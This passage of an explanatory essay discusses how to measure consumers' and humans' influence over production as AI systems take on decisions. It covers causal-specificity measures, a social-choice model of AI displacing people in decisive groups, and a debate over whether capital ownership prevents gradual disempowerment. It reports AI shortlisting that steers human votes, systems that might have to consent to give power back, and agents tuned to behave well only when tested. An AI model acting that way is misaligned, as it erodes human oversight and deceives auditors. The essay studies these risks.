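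The fraction can also understate consumers' power, because it measures only how much of the variation in output came from their using that power. People's taste for table salt hardly changes, so it causes almost none of the variation in salt output, however strongly salt makers would respond if it did. The slope measures how strongly they would respond, and so how much power consumers hold.

Janzing and colleagues draw a similar line between actual and potential influence, using information theory. Mutual information measures how much we can learn about Y from the usual variation in X. Channel capacity is the largest value it could reach if somebody varied X in the most revealing way. They prefer mutual information, partly because it is hard to estimate the effect of values of X that rarely or never occur. For consumer sovereignty, the rare values matter more, because Hutt defined it as a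 power to demand or refrain from demanding, and people may hold that power for years without using it. Unusual events such as health scares and boycotts are therefore valuable evidence.

Economists often test whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another, but this kind of test could miss consumers' influence completely. Transfer entropy is an information-theoretic version of this test. Janzing and colleagues describe two series that copy each other. In the Galbraith problem, this would mean that each month's output copies the previous month's taste, and each month's taste copies the previous month's output. Output two months ago then predicts this month's output perfectly, so knowing past tastes adds nothing and the transfer entropy from taste to output is zero, even though taste completely determines the next month's output.

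Janzing and colleagues also want the strength of the link from X to Y to be independent of what caused X. This is sensible when studying a single link, but it means that no measure of the link from taste to output can show where the taste came from. A man who wants a Mustang because of Ford's advertising counts the same as a man who has always wanted one. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of a link therefore does not measure how much a cause contributes to the result. To judge consumers' contribution, a researcher has to separate wants that arise independently of producers from wants that producers created.

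### Switches and dials

Consumers may control how much a factory makes without controlling what kind of goods it makes. Their control then lacks what the philosopher of science James Woodward calls specificity. A cause is specific to the extent that different settings of it produce different effects, as with a dial. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, examines Woodward's suggestion that specificity explains the distinction biologists make between permissive and instructive causes. A permissive cause, such as a protein that merely triggers the growth of a body part, acts like a switch, whereas an instructive cause shapes what grows.

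Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose measuring in bits how specifically a cause controls its effect. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that each winter the people of a town are equally likely to want no boots, ankle boots, knee boots or felt boots. If the factory makes exactly what they want, their wants convey 2 bits to its output. If it makes ankle boots whenever they want boots of any kind, their wants convey only 0.81 bits, because they determine whether the factory makes boots but not which kind.

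These numbers depend on how often each want occurs. If the town wants no boots in only one winter out of a hundred, and wants the three kinds equally often in the others, the responsive factory scores 1.65 bits and the other scores 0.08, although neither has changed how it behaves. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity has no definite value until a researcher chooses a probability distribution over the cause's states. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) gives definitions that work for any such distribution, so a researcher could give extra weight to rare but important wants. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) adds that mutual information captures only one dimension of Woodward's idea of specificity.

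An elasticity for boots would be the same whether people could only turn production on or off or could also influence which kinds were made, as long as they never wanted just one kind. Soviet shoppers after 1962 could influence the food supply but not the style of a coat, so their influence was close to on-off.

### Decisions that never reach a shop

Company boards and ministries make many of the largest decisions about production, such as whether to build a data centre. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to measure who influences such decisions. A group of members is decisive if its agreement settles the outcome, and a decisive group is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Their three metrics are how decisive groups are distributed, how large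 the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive group, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems replace two of the directors, there are still ten groups of three, but only one consists entirely of people. The change shows up in the groups' membership but not in their size. If the two directors instead leave and nobody replaces them, two people are enough for a majority, so the group size falls from three to two.

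Moon and Boudreaux call the replacement "AI enfranchisement" and the departure "human disenfranchisement". Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle mechanism. Suppose all five directors are human and choose between two sites for a factory, but an AI system picked those two from a list of fifty. The final vote looks entirely human, so an auditor can detect the problem only by applying the same analysis to the shortlisting, where one AI system decided alone. A shopping agent that shows its user three kettles out of three hundred has the same kind of influence.

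At the model's end point, a single minimal group is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the state to watch for, because people might be unable to return from it. The group need not consist of AI systems, so the description would also fit a small human elite.

Counting groups suits boards and ministries better than shops. No particular group of shoppers settles how many eggs farmers produce, since every purchase counts a little and output changes by small amounts. Counting groups also leaves out how well each director understands the decision. Group membership complements elasticities, which describe how firms respond to customers, by showing who is responding.

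### Whether owning the machines keeps people in charge

The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues concerns ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, and competition gives no obvious reason for the systems to own anything. Even if they earned wages, it would be easy to make more of them, which would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The post expects power to concentrate among a few people, and considers the disempowerment of everybody about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader likewise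 argued that companies' actions don't diverge much from their shareholders' interests.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) replies that people could lose their position even if they owned all the capital at the start and everything happened peacefully. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance in the Industrial Revolution, despite its wealth, as new kinds of capital became more productive. Owners would have to keep moving their money into the right new firms, which is hard when the economy is changing rapidly. They would also depend more on the state to enforce their property rights. If they lived entirely off shares and lost them, they would have no wages to fall back on, as a worker who loses her savings does.

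Defenders of this view also point out that formal rights can survive without real power. British customs officers still collect revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say over how the government spends it. The history only partly fits their case, because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II fled from an invasion and a rebellion. Later monarchs gave up most of what remained with much less resistance, perhaps because they remembered what had happened to Charles and James.

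The ownership argument is convincing against the claim that humans as a whole would automatically run out of money, but it is a much weaker defence of consumer sovereignty. If a few thousand people own nearly everything, output will follow their wants, and the other eight billion will have lost most of their influence as buyers. Ownership can become this concentrated without anybody planning it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes Thomas Piketty's finding that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If two groups each own half of all capital and reinvest everything, but one earns 8 per cent a year and the other 4 per cent, the first will own about three quarters after thirty years.

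People can also legally own output without being able to use it. In the growth example, people might own all 400 units of output while using only 80. Whether they are in charge depends on whether they could use 100 if they wanted to. One shareholder can sell shares to another and spend the money, but that takes nothing out of the company. Shareholders as a group get more to spend only if companies pay out more and invest less, or if they borrow. In Ely and Szentes's machine-only economy, people can't take anything out even though they own everything.

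People could own 100 per cent of company stock whether or not they had kept real control of the companies, so a measure of ownership should track how much owners receive and what happens when they ask for more. If shareholders vote for higher dividends and the company builds fewer data centres, they have kept real control.

Not everybody agrees that a loss of human influence would be bad. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful handover is much less troubling if AI agents deserve control over the future as much as human children do. If machines do have interests that matter, the human absorption share leaves out some of the beneficiaries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that well-designed AI might serve people better than their own decisions do. In that case, the share of decisions that humans make would fall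 while people get more of what they want.

### Data, delay and gaming

Cloud providers and the companies behind shopping agents hold much of the data these measures need and have little reason to publish it. Comparing agents with their users also requires a human baseline, which costs much more than running the agents. When people split about evenly between two products, measuring a change in their choices to within 2 percentage points takes about 5,000 people for each stated preference. Cherep and colleagues compared 17 models with just 30 people.

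Some measures would react quickly enough to be useful. If the growth example took twenty years at a steady pace, the human absorption share would fall by about 4 points in the first year and reach 50 per cent after five, below the Soviet share of 1937. Interpreting the fall would take longer, because for several years companies could reasonably say that they were investing for customers who hadn't arrived yet. Estimating how investment responds to households also requires a fall in household demand that companies didn't cause, which might not happen when researchers need it. Even then, the answer may stay uncertain. For medicines, Acemoglu and Linn estimated a market-size elasticity of 4 to 6, while Dubois and colleagues estimated 0.23, partly because they measured the market differently.

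*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the slow pace of disempowerment as an advantage, because people could study the problem as it develops and use AI to help solve it. RAND's interview raises the concern that by the time people wanted control back, they might have lost the skills to exercise it, AI systems might be part of so many decisions that removing them would be very expensive, and the systems in charge would have to agree to hand power over. Both could be right about different decisions. A shopper can stop using an AI agent tomorrow, but a hospital that no longer employs anyone who knows how to order medicines can't easily do without one.

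If a measure carries rewards or penalties, some people will try to meet it without serving its purpose, as Soviet factories did by making shoes nobody wanted. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisions about areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. A company could meet such a requirement by hiring someone to sign whatever the AI system recommends, and the membership of its decisive groups would still look satisfactory. Planting bad recommendations would expose this, because the person would sign those too. Similarly, a company that knows its shopping agent will be tested could make the agent behave well in the kinds of shop that testers use. Auditors could reduce this risk by buying through ordinary accounts in real shops and changing the test often.

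Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A supermarket chain that lets AI choose its stock could return the job to its human buyers in a few randomly chosen shops for a month each year. If those shops ran out of milk, the chain would know that it could no longer do without the AI. If they ran well but stocked different goods, comparing sales in the two groups of shops would help show whether the AI or the human buyers understood customers better.
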